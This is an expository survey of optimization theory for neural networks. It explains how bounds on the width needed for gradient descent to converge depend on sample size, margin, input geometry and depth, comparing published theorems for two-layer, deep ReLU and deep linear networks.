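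Montanari and Zhong also point out that these proofs depend essentially on the slack in an inequality. Outputs of 0.1 and 10 are both correct for the label $+1$, but the squared loss penalizes both, so the result does not extend to driving the squared loss to zero.

### Labels that come from a suitable function

Su and Yang keep the squared loss and restrict the labels instead. They use the two-layer ReLU network of Du and colleagues, initialize its neurons in pairs, and train only the hidden layer. Each input $x$ comes from a fixed distribution on a sphere of fixed dimension, and its label is $f^*(x)$ for some fixed function $f^*$.

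When the input dimension is fixed, the smallest kernel eigenvalue goes to zero as $n$ grows, but the large eigenvalues, suitably normalized, converge to those of a fixed integral operator that depends only on the input distribution. Su and Yang assume that $f^*$ is a combination of eigenfunctions from finitely many of the operator's largest eigenvalues. The labels then lie almost entirely in directions that gradient descent fits quickly, so the directions with tiny eigenvalues hardly matter. Su and Yang's worked example has uniformly distributed inputs and polynomial targets.

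Under this assumption, with a width of order $n\log n$, gradient descent brings the root-mean-square training error down to order $1/\sqrt n$, at a rate that does not slow as $n$ grows. The average squared loss per example is then of order $1/n$, and the sum over all examples falls from order $n$ to order one, but not to zero. Some error remains because a finite sample differs from the full distribution, which leaves a small part of the labels in the slow directions.

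The theorem also requires stopping early, after on the order of $\log n$ steps. The required width grows with the length of training, so this proof gives no single width that works for unlimited time. The stopping time also depends on which eigenvalues $f^*$ involves, which is a problem in practice because $f^*$ is unknown. *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* similarly criticizes Su and Yang's width for requiring perfect information about the target function. Su and Yang suggest that using He's initialization instead of the paired neurons might require $n^2$ neurons, though this may only be an artifact of the analysis.

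The factor $n$ in this width has a different origin from the one in the kernel bound of Banerjee and colleagues. For a tolerated root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$, and apart from constants that depend on $f^*$ and the input distribution, the more general theorem of Su and Yang requires

$$m\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\log n}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt n$ in this formula gives $n\log n$. If an error of 0.1 is enough, the required width grows only like $\log n$.

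## Does easier data need less width?

A theorem that allows arbitrary labels has to cover the worst possible labels, and this accounts for most of the powers of $n$ in the required width. For classification, a width that grows like $\log n$ is enough if the labels follow a pattern that can be identified from the gradients of the random starting network. The same growth in $n$ is enough for the squared loss, with nearly arbitrary labels, if the inputs are almost perpendicular to one another. However, the classification width also grows as a power of the inverse margin, so it can be large when the margin is tiny, and nearly perpendicular inputs need a great many coordinates.

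### The margin

Ji and Telgarsky (2019) prove the classification result in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*. Like Du and colleagues, they train only the hidden layer, with the same network, unit-length inputs and starting weights. The labels are $\pm1$, and training minimizes the average logistic loss over the examples. They use a margin $\gamma$ in place of $\lambda_0$.

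Suppose we choose, for every possible starting weight vector $w$, a direction $v(w)$ of length at most 1 in which a neuron starting at $w$ should move. The data have margin $\gamma$ if some choice of $v$ satisfies

$$y_i\,\mathbb E_w\big[\,v(w)\cdot x_i\ \mathbf 1\{w\cdot x_i>0\}\,\big]\ \ge\ \gamma\quad\text{for every } i,$$

where $w$ is a standard Gaussian. The left side measures how fast these movements push the output on $x_i$ towards the correct sign. A random neuron is active on $x_i$ only half the time, so $\gamma$ is at most $\frac12$.

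A positive $\lambda_0$ means that small weight changes can move the $n$ predictions in any combination of directions. A positive margin $\gamma$ requires only one combination, in which each prediction moves towards its own label. Near-duplicate inputs with the same label therefore make $\lambda_0$ small but not $\gamma$. For two inputs 1 degree apart, $\lambda_0$ is about 0.003 whatever the labels are, but $\gamma$ is about 0.5 if the labels agree and about 0.007 if they differ.

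If a linear classifier separates the data with margin $\gamma_0$, moving every neuron in the same direction gives $\gamma\ge\gamma_0/2$. Ji and Telgarsky also study noisy 2-XOR data, which no linear classifier can separate. Only one of the first two coordinates of each input is nonzero, and the label depends on which one it is. The other $d-2$ coordinates are random signs unrelated to the label. Ji and Telgarsky prove that $\gamma\ge1/(60d)$ for this data. If the training set contains all $2^d$ possible inputs, then $d=\log_2 n$, so $1/\gamma$ grows no faster than $\log n$.

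The full 2-XOR set contains the opposite of every input. This gives far more than $d$ opposite pairs, so $\lambda_0$ is zero. A theorem whose width bound has $\lambda_0$ in the denominator therefore gives no finite width for this data set.

### From the margin to a width

The proof compares gradient descent with a set of target weights that shift each neuron $r$ from its starting weights $w_r$ by $\rho\,a_r v(w_r)/\sqrt m$. Taken together as one vector, these shifts have length at most $\rho$. If no neuron switches on or off, they raise $y_if(x_i)$ by $\rho$ times an average of $m$ independent terms, one per neuron, and the expected value of this average is at least $\gamma$. The chance that the average falls below $\gamma/2$ shrinks exponentially with $m\gamma^2$. There are $n$ such averages, one per training example, so a width of order $\log(n/\delta)/\gamma^2$ is enough to keep them all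 at or above $\gamma/2$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The outputs at initialization are at most $\sqrt{2\log(4n/\delta)}$, and the logistic loss falls off exponentially once the output has the right sign. The target weights therefore have a loss below $\varepsilon/4$ if

$$\rho=\frac4\gamma\left(\sqrt{2\log\frac{4n}\delta}+\log\frac4\varepsilon\right).$$

Gradient descent keeps approaching the target until its own loss is comparably small. A ReLU network's output equals the inner product of its hidden weights with their gradient, so at each step the network agrees with a linear model, for which the logistic loss is convex. With $W_t$ for the weights after $t$ steps, $W^*$ for the target and a step size $\eta\le1$, this leads to

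$$\eta\,\mathcal L(W_t)\ \le\ \|W_t-W^*\|^2-\|W_{t+1}-W^*\|^2+\frac{\eta\varepsilon}2 .$$

The squared distance starts at no more than $\rho^2$ and cannot become negative, so summing the inequality over $T$ steps shows that the average loss over those steps is at most $\rho^2/(\eta T)+\varepsilon/2$. After $T=2\rho^2/(\eta\varepsilon)$ steps, this average is at most $\varepsilon$.

Gradient descent is guaranteed to reach average loss $\varepsilon$ in $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. This is weaker than the exponential decrease under the PL inequality. A single misclassified example adds at least $(\log 2)/n$ to the average loss, so guaranteeing that every example is classified correctly requires $\varepsilon$ below that value, and hence about $n/\gamma^2$ steps.

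The argument still has to show that few neurons switch. Each neuron travels at most $R=4\rho/(\gamma\sqrt m)$, so roughly $mR$ neurons can switch on a given input. They all started within $R$ of their switching point and enter the output with a factor $1/\sqrt m$, so their starting weights can disturb the comparison by about $\sqrt m\,R^2$, which is of order $\rho^2/(\gamma^2\sqrt m)$. Keeping this well below the gain of $\rho\gamma$ requires $m$ to be of order $\rho^2/\gamma^6$. The theorem asks for

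$$m\ \ge\ \frac{4096\,\rho^2}{\gamma^6},$$

which is of order $\gamma^{-8}\big(\log(n/\delta)+\log^2(1/\varepsilon)\big)$, since $\rho$ contains another factor $1/\gamma$.

With $\gamma=0.1$ and both $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ at 1%, this comes to $8.0\times10^{14}$ neurons for a thousand examples and $9.9\times10^{14}$ for a million. The width barely depends on $n$, but it is still enormous.

### Lowering the exponent from 8 to 2

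Munteanu and colleagues cut the width to order $\gamma^{-2}\log n$ with their paired neurons. The pairs cancel at the start however long their weight vectors are, so the starting weights can be made long enough, relative to how far they move in training, that no neuron needs to switch. This removes the disturbance that led to $\gamma^{-8}$, and the width only has to be large enough to keep the $n$ averages close to their means.

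For $\gamma=0.1$ and a million examples, $\gamma^{-2}\log n$ is about 1,400, before constant factors. The width no longer depends on $\varepsilon$, and the number of steps is of order $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$. As with the squared loss, the reduction in width comes from keeping the network closer to its linearization.

Whether the 2-XOR result is useful in practice also depends on the exponent. For Ji and Telgarsky's choice of $v$, the margin integral is about $0.22/d$, so their constant of 60 is larger than necessary. For $d=20$, there are about a million inputs and $\gamma$ is at least about 0.012. Although $\gamma^{-8}$ is polylogarithmic in $n$, it is about $2\times10^{15}$ here, more than the square of the number of examples. By contrast, $\gamma^{-2}\log n$ is about 100,000, a tenth of the number of examples.

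A newer theorem in *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers other smooth convex losses whose slope is never larger in magnitude than the loss itself. It also uses paired neurons, but the width it requires grows with the eighth power of the distance from the starting weights to a low-loss solution. That distance is about $1/\gamma$ up to logarithmic factors, so the width is again of order $\gamma^{-8}$ up to such factors.

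### How much width a small margin requires

Several lower bounds show that the width must grow with some power of $1/\gamma$, but most of them apply to a method of proof rather than to gradient descent itself.

| What the bound applies to | Width needed | Data |
|---|---|---|
| any two-layer ReLU network, however trained | 1/γ | alternating points on a circle |
| proofs that need the starting gradients to separate the classes | γ^(−1/2) | four 2-XOR inputs |
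| the same proofs | (1/γ) log n | alternating points on a circle |
| proofs that also move each neuron in the direction v(w) | γ^(−2) log n | points in two dimensions |

The bound $\gamma^{-1/2}$ comes from Ji and Telgarsky. Their argument uses four 2-XOR inputs that differ only in the first two coordinates. The coordinates they share account for nearly all of their length, so a random neuron is usually active on all four or on none, and it distinguishes between them with probability of order $1/\sqrt d$. If $d\ge20$ and the network has at most $\sqrt{d-2}/4$ neurons, then with probability at least one half the gradients at initialization fail to separate the two classes. Ji and Telgarsky note that gradient descent might still succeed at such widths, but showing it would take a different kind of analysis.

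Munteanu and colleagues place $n$ equally spaced points on a circle and alternate their labels, which gives a margin $\gamma$ of order $1/n$. A two-layer ReLU network without biases is linear along each ray from the origin, so moving each point along its ray onto a diamond-shaped path does not change the sign of the network's output. Along that path, the output of a network of width $m$ is piecewise linear with order $m$ bends, while fitting alternating labels requires at least one bend for every three consecutive points. A network much narrower than $1/\gamma$ therefore misclassifies a constant fraction of the points, whatever its weights.

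The extra logarithm appears if the gradients at initialization must separate the points. Every group of four consecutive points then needs a neuron that switches within the group, and a random neuron does so with probability of order $1/n$. Covering all $n/4$ groups by chance takes order $n\log n$ neurons, just as collecting a full set of $n$ cards takes about $n\log n$ random draws.

The target weights used in these proofs require a width of order $\gamma^{-2}\log n$. Munteanu and colleagues found a better target in two dimensions that needs only $\gamma^{-1}\log n$ neurons. Their construction loses this advantage in three dimensions, so the best exponent is still unknown. They conjecture that any algorithm needs a width of $\gamma^{-2}$, up to logarithmic factors. Their candidate for proving this is a set of $1/\gamma^2$ random points with random labels in about $\log(1/\gamma)$ dimensions,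 but they have not proved that its margin is large enough for the argument.

The limits on kernel-type proofs do not rule out better results for real networks. *Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes* (2022) cites a related gap in the number of training examples. Any kernel method needs about $d^2/\varepsilon$ examples to learn 2-XOR to a test error of $\varepsilon$, but ReLU networks outside the kernel regime can learn it with $d/\varepsilon$.

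### Deeper networks

Ji and Telgarsky's proof relies on the output scaling in proportion to the hidden weights. But in a network with several trained layers, doubling all the weights multiplies the output by at least four. In *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2019) avoid the need for proportionality by allowing a constant gap between the network and its linearization. An earlier analysis by Cao and Gu required that gap to be smaller than the target error $\varepsilon$, which led to a width of order $\varepsilon^{-14}$.

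One analysis compares a network of depth $L$ and width $m$ with linear models whose features are the network's gradients at initialization. If such a model reaches a loss of $\varepsilon$ with weights within $R/\sqrt m$ of their initial values, gradient descent on the network takes on the order of $L^2R^2/\varepsilon$ steps to reach a loss of $3\varepsilon$. The required width is $R^8L^{22}$, up to logarithmic factors. If the initial gradients separate the data with margin $\gamma$, then $R$ is about $1/\gamma$ and the required width is about $L^{22}/\gamma^8$, again up to logarithmic factors.

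Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, reduced this to $L^{16}/\gamma^8$. They bound the linearization gap by about $L^{8/3}D^{4/3}/m^{1/6}$, where $D$ is the distance travelled in their scaling of the weights. Keeping the gap below a constant requires $m$ of order $L^{16}D^8$, and they show that $D$ is about $1/\gamma$. The earlier analysis had an extra factor of $L^{1/3}$ in the gap, which adds a factor of $(L^{1/3})^6 = L^2$ to the width, and an extra $\sqrt L$ in the distance, which adds $(\sqrt L)^8 = L^4$. Together these account for the $L^6$ difference between the two results.

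At five layers, the factor falls from $2.4\times10^{15}$ to $1.5\times10^{11}$. The result covers only training loss. For their guarantees on new data, Li and colleagues need an additional factor of $n^3d$, so the required width is no longer logarithmic in $n$.

Chen and colleagues also looked for the smallest width at which five-layer networks fit two classes of CIFAR-10 images perfectly, with between 100 and 10,000 training images. They describe the growth of this width with the number of images $n$ as polylogarithmic. But $\log^3 n$ and $n^{0.45}$ both grow by a factor of about 8 over that range, so the experiment can't distinguish a power of the logarithm from a small power of $n$.

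### Random labels bring the polynomial back

The margin $\gamma$ measures how well the labels match the inputs, so it shrinks when the labels are random. The gradient feature $\phi_i(w)$ of example $i$ equals $x_i$ if a neuron with weights $w$ is active on that example and zero otherwise. Averaging the $n$ margin inequalities shows that $\gamma$ is at most the root-mean-square length of $\frac1n\sum_i y_i\phi_i$. If the labels are independent coin flips, the cross terms have mean zero and the expected square of this bound is $\frac1{n^2}\cdot\frac n2=\frac1{2n}$, so the margin is typically at most of order $1/\sqrt n$.

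Ji and Telgarsky state that the margin $\gamma$ is at most $1/\sqrt{20n}$ for 90% of random labelings. That constant is too small, because perpendicular inputs have a margin of about $1/\sqrt{2n}$ whatever their labels. Markov's inequality gives a limit of $\sqrt{5/n}$, which is still of order $1/\sqrt n$. At a margin of that order, the width bound $\gamma^{-8}$ becomes $n^4$ and $\gamma^{-2}$ becomes $n$.

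The margin cannot be arbitrarily small if $\lambda_0$ is positive. Choose coefficients $c$ with $H^\infty c=y$, where $H^\infty$ is the limiting kernel matrix, and let $v(w)=\sum_i c_i\phi_i(w)$. Every example then satisfies the margin inequality with the value 1. The length of $v(w)$ is at most $\|X\|\,\|c\|\le\|X\|\sqrt n/\lambda_0$, so rescaling it to length at most 1 gives

$$\gamma\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda_0}{\sqrt n\,\|X\|}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac1{\gamma^2}\ \le\ \frac{n\,\|X\|^2}{\lambda_0^2}\ \le\ \frac{n^2}{\lambda_0^2}.$$

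The middle expression is the width that Oymak and Soltanolkotabi need for smooth activations and the squared loss. The classification theorem of Munteanu and colleagues thus covers arbitrary labels with about the same polynomial width, and requires less width as the labels become easier.

The same happens in deep networks. When Chen and colleagues assume only that inputs from different classes are at least $\phi$ apart, their $R$ grows like $n^{3/2}/\sqrt\phi$, and the required width becomes $L^{22}n^{12}/\phi^4$. Inputs from the same class can be arbitrarily close.

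### Nearly perpendicular inputs

A small margin does not always require a wide network. For perpendicular inputs, the margin theorem requires about $n\log n$ neurons because its probability estimate allows each neuron's contribution to be as large as 1. The contributions here are all of order $1/\sqrt n$, so far fewer neurons are enough.

In *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025) proved that $4\log(n/\varepsilon)$ neurons are enough for the squared loss, where $\varepsilon$ here is the allowed failure probability. They train both layers with gradient flow, and the labels can be any numbers whose absolute values are bounded above and away from zero. The result holds for any overall scale of the initial weights, so it does not require the weights to stay near their initial values.

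The inputs must be close to perpendicular. For $n$ inputs of length one, the matrix of their inner products, with its diagonal set to zero, must have norm below $1/\sqrt n$ times the ratio of the smallest absolute label to the largest. For random inputs in a large dimension $d$, this norm is about $\sqrt{n/d}$, so the condition holds when $d\ge Cn^2$ for some constant $C$.

The logarithm comes from requiring every example to have at least one neuron that starts out active on it and whose output weight has the same sign as the label. A random neuron meets both conditions with probability $\frac14$, so none of the $m$ neurons meets them for a given example with probability $(3/4)^m$. The probability that some example among the $n$ has no such neuron is at most $n(3/4)^m$, which is below $\varepsilon$ once $m\ge4\log(n/\varepsilon)$. For exactly perpendicular inputs, the requirement is also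 necessary, since the network's output on an example without such a neuron never reaches the label. With many fewer than $\log_2 n$ neurons, some examples will probably start with no active neuron.

Each example must also keep at least one such neuron throughout training. Dana and colleagues assume that each output weight starts at least as large, in absolute value, as the length of its neuron's hidden weight vector. Gradient flow keeps the difference $a_r^2-\|w_r\|^2$ constant, so no output weight can change sign. If an example has a positive label and its prediction is zero or negative, gradient flow strengthens the most active neuron with a positive output weight. If the prediction is positive, some neuron with a positive output weight must already be active. The example therefore always has at least one active neuron with a positive output weight.

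The squared gradient therefore stays above a positive multiple of the loss, as in the PL inequality. When the loss is averaged over examples and time is rescaled by the width, the loss falls exponentially at a rate of at least order $1/n$. For exactly perpendicular inputs, the eventual rate is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$. Dana and colleagues conjecture that $1/\sqrt n$ is typical, and their experiments with 1,000 to 2,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions are consistent with this.

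PyTorch's default initialization violates the assumption about the starting weights, and Dana and colleagues give an example in which training fails when the assumption doesn't hold.

This network has few neurons but many parameters. For $n=1000$ and a 1% chance of failure, the theorem requires 47 neurons. If $C$ were 1, each neuron would have a million input weights, so the network would use 47 million weights to fit 1,000 numbers. A linear model could fit the same data with 1,000 weights.

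The requirement on $d$ is probably much stricter than necessary. Dana and colleagues trained 500 networks on inputs of dimension $d=100$, with width proportional to $\log n$. Training nearly always reached zero loss with up to about 2,900 examples and almost never with more than 3,100. A theorem that requires $d\ge Cn^2$ would cover only about 10 examples, if $C$ is 1. In experiments with other values of $d$, the number of examples at which training began to fail grew in proportion to $d$, whereas the theorem's limit grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$.

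Logarithmic width is also enough for some data in which inputs of the same class point in similar directions. Wang and Ma, in *Early Stage Convergence and Global Convergence of Training Mildly Parameterized Neural Networks*, assume that inner products are never negative within a class and never positive between the two classes, and add a more technical separation condition. Starting from very small hidden weights, gradient descent on a logistic-type loss then converges to zero loss with order $\log(n/\delta)$ neurons. If only the hidden layer is trained, with steps that grow as the loss falls, convergence is exponential. These data are also easy to separate linearly, since the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, defines a linear classifier that gets every example right.

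## How does the required width grow with depth?

In a deep network, a small change in an early layer passes through every later layer. Convergence proofs have to show that such changes don't grow too large along the way, and they usually do this by requiring wider layers as the depth $L$ increases. For ReLU networks whose hidden layers all have the same width $m$, the standard bounds on $m$ grow at least as fast as $L^{12}$. For networks without activations, the required width is known almost exactly. It has to grow roughly in proportion to $L$ if the starting weights are independent Gaussians, and it doesn't have to grow with depth if the starting matrices are orthogonal.

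Some of the papers count one or two layers more or fewer than others, which does not affect the exponents.

### How a change passes through the layers

Under He's scheme, the weights of a hidden layer have variance $2/m$. Multiplying a fixed vector by such a matrix doubles its squared length on average, and ReLU then removes about half of that squared length, so the signal keeps roughly the same length from layer to layer.

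Other vectors may be stretched more, but Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that a product of consecutive layers stretches any vector by a factor of at most order $\sqrt L$. According to them, one layer can stretch the worst direction by a factor of about 2, so multiplying the worst cases together would give a much looser bound of $2^L$, or about a billion for 30 layers. That bound is too large because the output of one layer rarely points in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

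*Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Du and Hu, 2019) proves the same bound for networks without activations, which makes the source of the $\sqrt L$ easier to see. For one fixed vector, the chance that the network changes its length by more than 10% is at most $e^{-cm/L}$. Covering every direction in $m$ dimensions would take about $e^{Cm}$ test vectors, so many that their failure probabilities could add up to more than 1. Du and Hu therefore split the $m$ coordinates into order $L$ blocks. Each block needs only $e^{c'm/L}$ test vectors, where $c'$ is smaller than $c$ if the blocks are small enough, so with high probability the network stretches any vector within a block by at most a constant factor. A general vector is a sum of order $L$ such pieces, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the network stretches it by at most order $\sqrt L$.

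During training, neurons also switch on and off. Suppose that no weight matrix has changed by more than $\omega$ in spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Allen-Zhu and colleagues show that, for a given input, at most order $m\omega^{2/3}L$ neurons per layer switch, and the layer's outputs move by at most order $\omega L^{5/2}$, ignoring logarithms. The exponent $2/3$ comes from the same counting argument as for two-layer ReLU networks. With weights of this size, switching $s$ neurons takes a combined movement of about $(s/m)^{3/2}$, so a movement of $\omega$ can switch about $m\omega^{2/3}$ neurons.

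These two bounds depend on each other, because neurons that switch change their layer's outputs, and those changes switch neurons in the next layer. Applying the bounds alternately would multiply the error by a constant at each layer, so it would again grow exponentially with depth. Allen-Zhu and colleagues avoid this by proving both bounds together in a single induction. They conclude that the entries of the tangent kernel matrix change by at most a fraction of about $\omega^{1/3}L^3$, so $\omega$ must be well below $L^{-9}$ for the kernel to stay nearly constant.

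Depth also pulls the inputs together. In a very wide ReLU network without biases, each layer shrinks a small angle $\theta$ between two signals by about $\theta^2/(3\pi)$, so $1/\theta$ grows by about 0.1 per layer. Two inputs that start 60 degrees apart are only about 5 degrees apart after 100 layers. The convergence proof requires the inputs to stay distinct at the last hidden layer, so it assumes that the minimum distance $\delta$ between inputs is at most of order $1/L$. Inputs this close together lose only a constant fraction of their distance over all $L$ layers.

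Any data set can meet this assumption, because $\delta$ is only a lower bound on the distances and can always be made smaller. But the required width contains a factor of $1/\delta^8$, so for inputs a fixed distance apart, setting $\delta\approx1/L$ raises the apparent $L^{12}$ dependence on depth to $L^{20}$.

### Exponential or polynomial in the depth

Two of the authors of the two-layer $n^6$ theorem, Simon Du and Xiyu Zhai, also took part in the first extension of that argument to deep networks with smooth activations such as softplus. Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, train all layers with the squared loss and require

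$$m\ \gtrsim\ 2^{O(L)}\,\max\left\{\frac{n^4}{\lambda^4},\ \frac n\delta,\ \frac{n^2}{\lambda^2}\log\frac{Ln}\delta\right\},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted failure probability and $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of one part of the infinite-width kernel, the part that comes from the last hidden layer's weights. The first term keeps the kernel stable during training. The second keeps the signals at a normal size at the start, and the third brings the kernel close to its limit. At two layers the condition is of order $n^4$, less than the $n^6$ for ReLU, because a smooth activation has no kink.

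The exponential dependence on depth comes from how the proof tracks errors. Each layer's kernel is a function of the previous layer's kernel, and an error can grow by a constant factor from one layer to the next. After $L$ layers, an initial error of $E$ may have grown to $2^{O(L)}E$, so the error in the first layer must be exponentially small in $L$. The step size must also be exponentially small in $L$.

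At the same time, Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved a polynomial bound for ReLU networks, with an explicit width of order $n^{24}L^{12}/\delta^8$ for a network with one output, where $\delta$ is again the minimum distance. The groups disagreed about how to compare these results. Du and colleagues pointed out that the fully connected networks in use are not extremely deep, while data sets can be very large. They gave the examples of VGG, with 16 layers, and ImageNet, with about a million images. A high power of $n$ therefore increases the required width more than an exponential in $L$ does. They quoted Allen-Zhu and colleagues' bound as $n^{30}L^{30}\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$. Allen-Zhu and colleagues later removed the dependence on $\varepsilon$, which they say required changing half a line of the proof.

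Allen-Zhu and colleagues objected in turn that $\lambda$ comes from a matrix defined by a recursion through all the layers. Du and colleagues had proved only that $\lambda$ is positive, so $1/\lambda$ might be very large, even exponential in the depth. The objection is fair, because a width condition containing an unknown function of $L$ does not determine how the width grows with $L$. Du and colleagues also say in a footnote that the exponential dependence on depth may be avoidable for ReLU with carefully chosen starting weights.

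### From n²⁴ to n⁸

The power 24 comes from comparing how far the weights may move with how far they do move, as in the two-layer proof. ReLU's kink adds an error to the predicted drop in the loss at each step. Relative to the loss, and apart from a common factor, this error is of order $nL^2\omega^{1/3}$, while the guaranteed progress is of order $\delta/n^2$. Keeping the error below the progress requires $\omega$ to be at most of order $\delta^3/(n^9L^6)$. The weights travel a distance of up to $n^3/(\delta\sqrt m)$, so the proof needs

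$$\sqrt m\ \gtrsim\ \frac{n^3}{\delta}\cdot\frac{n^9L^6}{\delta^3}=\frac{n^{12}L^6}{\delta^4}.$$

Squaring this gives the stated width. The factor $L^{12}$ comes entirely from the $L^2$ in the kink error, which the proof cubes, because $\omega$ appears to the power $1/3$, and then squares. This error would not arise with a smooth activation.

Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, lowered the required width to $n^8L^{12}/\delta^4$ for the same network and starting weights, partly by proving a better lower bound on the gradient. Allen-Zhu and colleagues take the example with the largest error and look for neurons in the last hidden layer that are close to switching on that example but on no other. A tiny random change in such a neuron's weights can add or remove that example's contribution to the gradient while everything else stays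 fixed, so the contributions cannot always cancel. About $\delta m/n$ neurons qualify. But that example may account for only $1/n$ of the total loss, so Zou and Gu repeat the argument for all $n$ examples. The groups of neurons don't overlap, so their contributions to the squared gradient add up, and its lower bound improves by a factor of $n$.

Zou and Gu also prove a tighter bound on the length of the path that gradient descent takes. The earlier proof bounded the length of each step using the largest gradient possible at the current loss, then summed these bounds. Zou and Gu instead compare the length of each step with the drop in the square root of the loss, much as in the shorter path estimate for smooth two-layer networks. The loss drops in proportion to the squared gradient, and the gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the square root of the loss, so each step is at most $n/\sqrt{\delta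 m}$ times as long as that drop, up to constants. The drops sum to at most the initial square root of the loss, so the path's length is at most of order $n/\sqrt{\delta m}$, up to logarithms.

The permitted movement also increases. Comparing the kink error with the actual gradient instead of its largest possible size raises the older limit of $\delta^3/(n^9L^6)$ to $\delta^{3/2}/(n^{9/2}L^6)$. The better gradient bound accounts for the remaining factor of $n^{3/2}$.

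| Quantity, without constants and logarithms | Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Zou and Gu |
|---|---|---|
| movement the proof permits | δ³/(n⁹L⁶) | δ^(3/2)/(n³L⁶) |
| length of the path | n³/(δ√m) | n/√(δm) |
| required width | n²⁴L¹²/δ⁸ | n⁸L¹²/δ⁴ |
| steps, times log(1/ε) | n⁶L²/δ² | n²L²/δ |

None of this changes the power of $L$. The newer analysis states that the normalized outputs of any two inputs stay at least $\delta/2$ apart at every layer, but it omits the restriction to $\delta$ of order $1/L$. Without that restriction, the statement is false in a very deep network for inputs that start far apart, because the angles between them shrink. With it, a data set with well-separated inputs needs a width of order $L^{16}$.

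For two-layer networks, Zou and Gu report an improvement on Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's ReLU bound of $n^9\|X\|^6/\delta^4$. But Oymak and Soltanolkotabi expect that the $n^9$ can be lowered to $n^5$. Their bound would then be at most $n^8/\delta^4$, since $\|X\|^2$ is at most $n$, and much smaller for well-spread inputs.

For stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of $B$ examples at each step, the proof in the same paper requires a width of order $n^{17}L^{12}/(B^4\delta^8)$. Individual steps can raise the loss, so the argument that the weights stay close to their starting point no longer works, and they may travel as far as $n^{5/2}/(\delta\sqrt{Bm})$. The distance the proof allows them to travel also shrinks, to $\delta^3B^{3/2}/(n^6L^6)$. When the batch is the whole data set, the method is ordinary gradient descent, but the formula gives $n^{13}L^{12}/\delta^8$ instead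 of $n^8L^{12}/\delta^4$, so at least that part of the difference comes from the proof and not from noise in the training.

### Deep linear networks

Without activations the network is a product of matrices,

$$f(x)=\alpha\,W_LW_{L-1}\cdots W_1x,$$

with a constant $\alpha$ that keeps the output at a normal size. Such a network can compute only linear functions, so gradient descent can at best reach the loss of ordinary linear regression, which is zero only if a linear function fits the labels. The loss is still not convex in the weights. The toy network $aw$ from the first section is the case with two layers of width one.

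No neurons switch on or off here, so depth matters only through the products. Du and Hu proved that gradient descent from Gaussian weights reaches the regression loss at an exponential rate if

$$m\ \gtrsim\ L\,r\,c^3\,d_{\text{out}},$$

leaving out logarithms and assuming that the best linear map has a norm of order one. Here $r$ is the rank of the input data, $d_{\text{out}}$ is the number of outputs, and $c$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of $X^\top X$. The theorem makes no assumption about the data, and the sample size enters only through $r$, which is never larger than $d$. The number of steps is of order $c\log(1/\varepsilon)$, the same as for linear regression, regardless of depth.

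To see why the width is linear in $L$, write each trained matrix as its starting value plus a change, and expand the product. In the convention with weights of order one, each layer changes by at most some distance $R$. A term in which only one layer has changed can arise in up to $L$ ways, and the unchanged matrices around it can stretch the signal by an extra factor of $\sqrt L$. Relative to the original product, these terms together have a size of about

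$$L\cdot\sqrt L\cdot\frac{R}{\sqrt m}.$$

The change needed to fit the labels is spread across the $L$ layers, so $R$ is proportional to $1/L$. Substituting this leaves $\sqrt{L/m}$, which is small when $m$ is much larger than $L$. Terms in which more layers change are powers of $\sqrt{L/m}$.

Orthogonal starting weights remove the factor $\sqrt L$. Orthogonal matrices rotate or reflect vectors, so they and their products preserve the length of every vector, apart from a common scale. The relative change is then of order $LR/\sqrt m$, which no longer depends on $L$. *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* (Hu, Xiao and Pennington, 2020) proves convergence under a width condition that depends on the data, the outputs and the failure probability, but not on the depth. Training takes about as many steps as linear regression.

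This probably does not carry over directly to ReLU networks. Hu and colleagues note that deep nonlinear networks with orthogonal weights preserve lengths and angles well only when the map from input to output is nearly linear. They suggest that their result explains why very deep networks of that kind do well in experiments.

### When narrow linear networks get stuck

With Gaussian weights, the required width must grow somewhat with depth. In the extreme case of width one, the network multiplies its input by $w_1w_2\cdots w_L$. If every weight is a standard Gaussian, the average of $\log|w|$ is about $-0.635$, so a product of 50 weights typically has a size of around $10^{-14}$. The gradient for each weight contains the product of all the others and is about as small. *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) proves that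 the number of steps needed to train such networks can be exponential in the depth, and its experiments suggest the same for some wider networks.

Hu and colleagues extended this to every width clearly below the depth. Suppose that all layers, including the input and output, have width at most of order $L^{1-\gamma}$ for some constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 (not the margin of the previous section). If $L$ is large, then with probability at least 0.9 the loss stays between 0.4 and 0.6 times the sum of the squared labels for the first $e^{\Omega(L^\gamma)}$ steps. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.5 times that sum, so during these steps the trained network does hardly better. The theorem covers step sizes up to $e^{cL^\gamma}$, so taking larger steps doesn't help.

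The reason is that a typical signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. With the usual scaling, each layer of width $m$ preserves a signal's squared length on average, but lowers the average of its logarithm by about $1/m$. After $L$ layers, the typical squared length is about $e^{-L/m}$, while rare random initializations with huge signals keep the average at one. With 1,000 layers, the typical squared length is about $10^{-45}$ at width 10 and about 0.37 at width 1,000.

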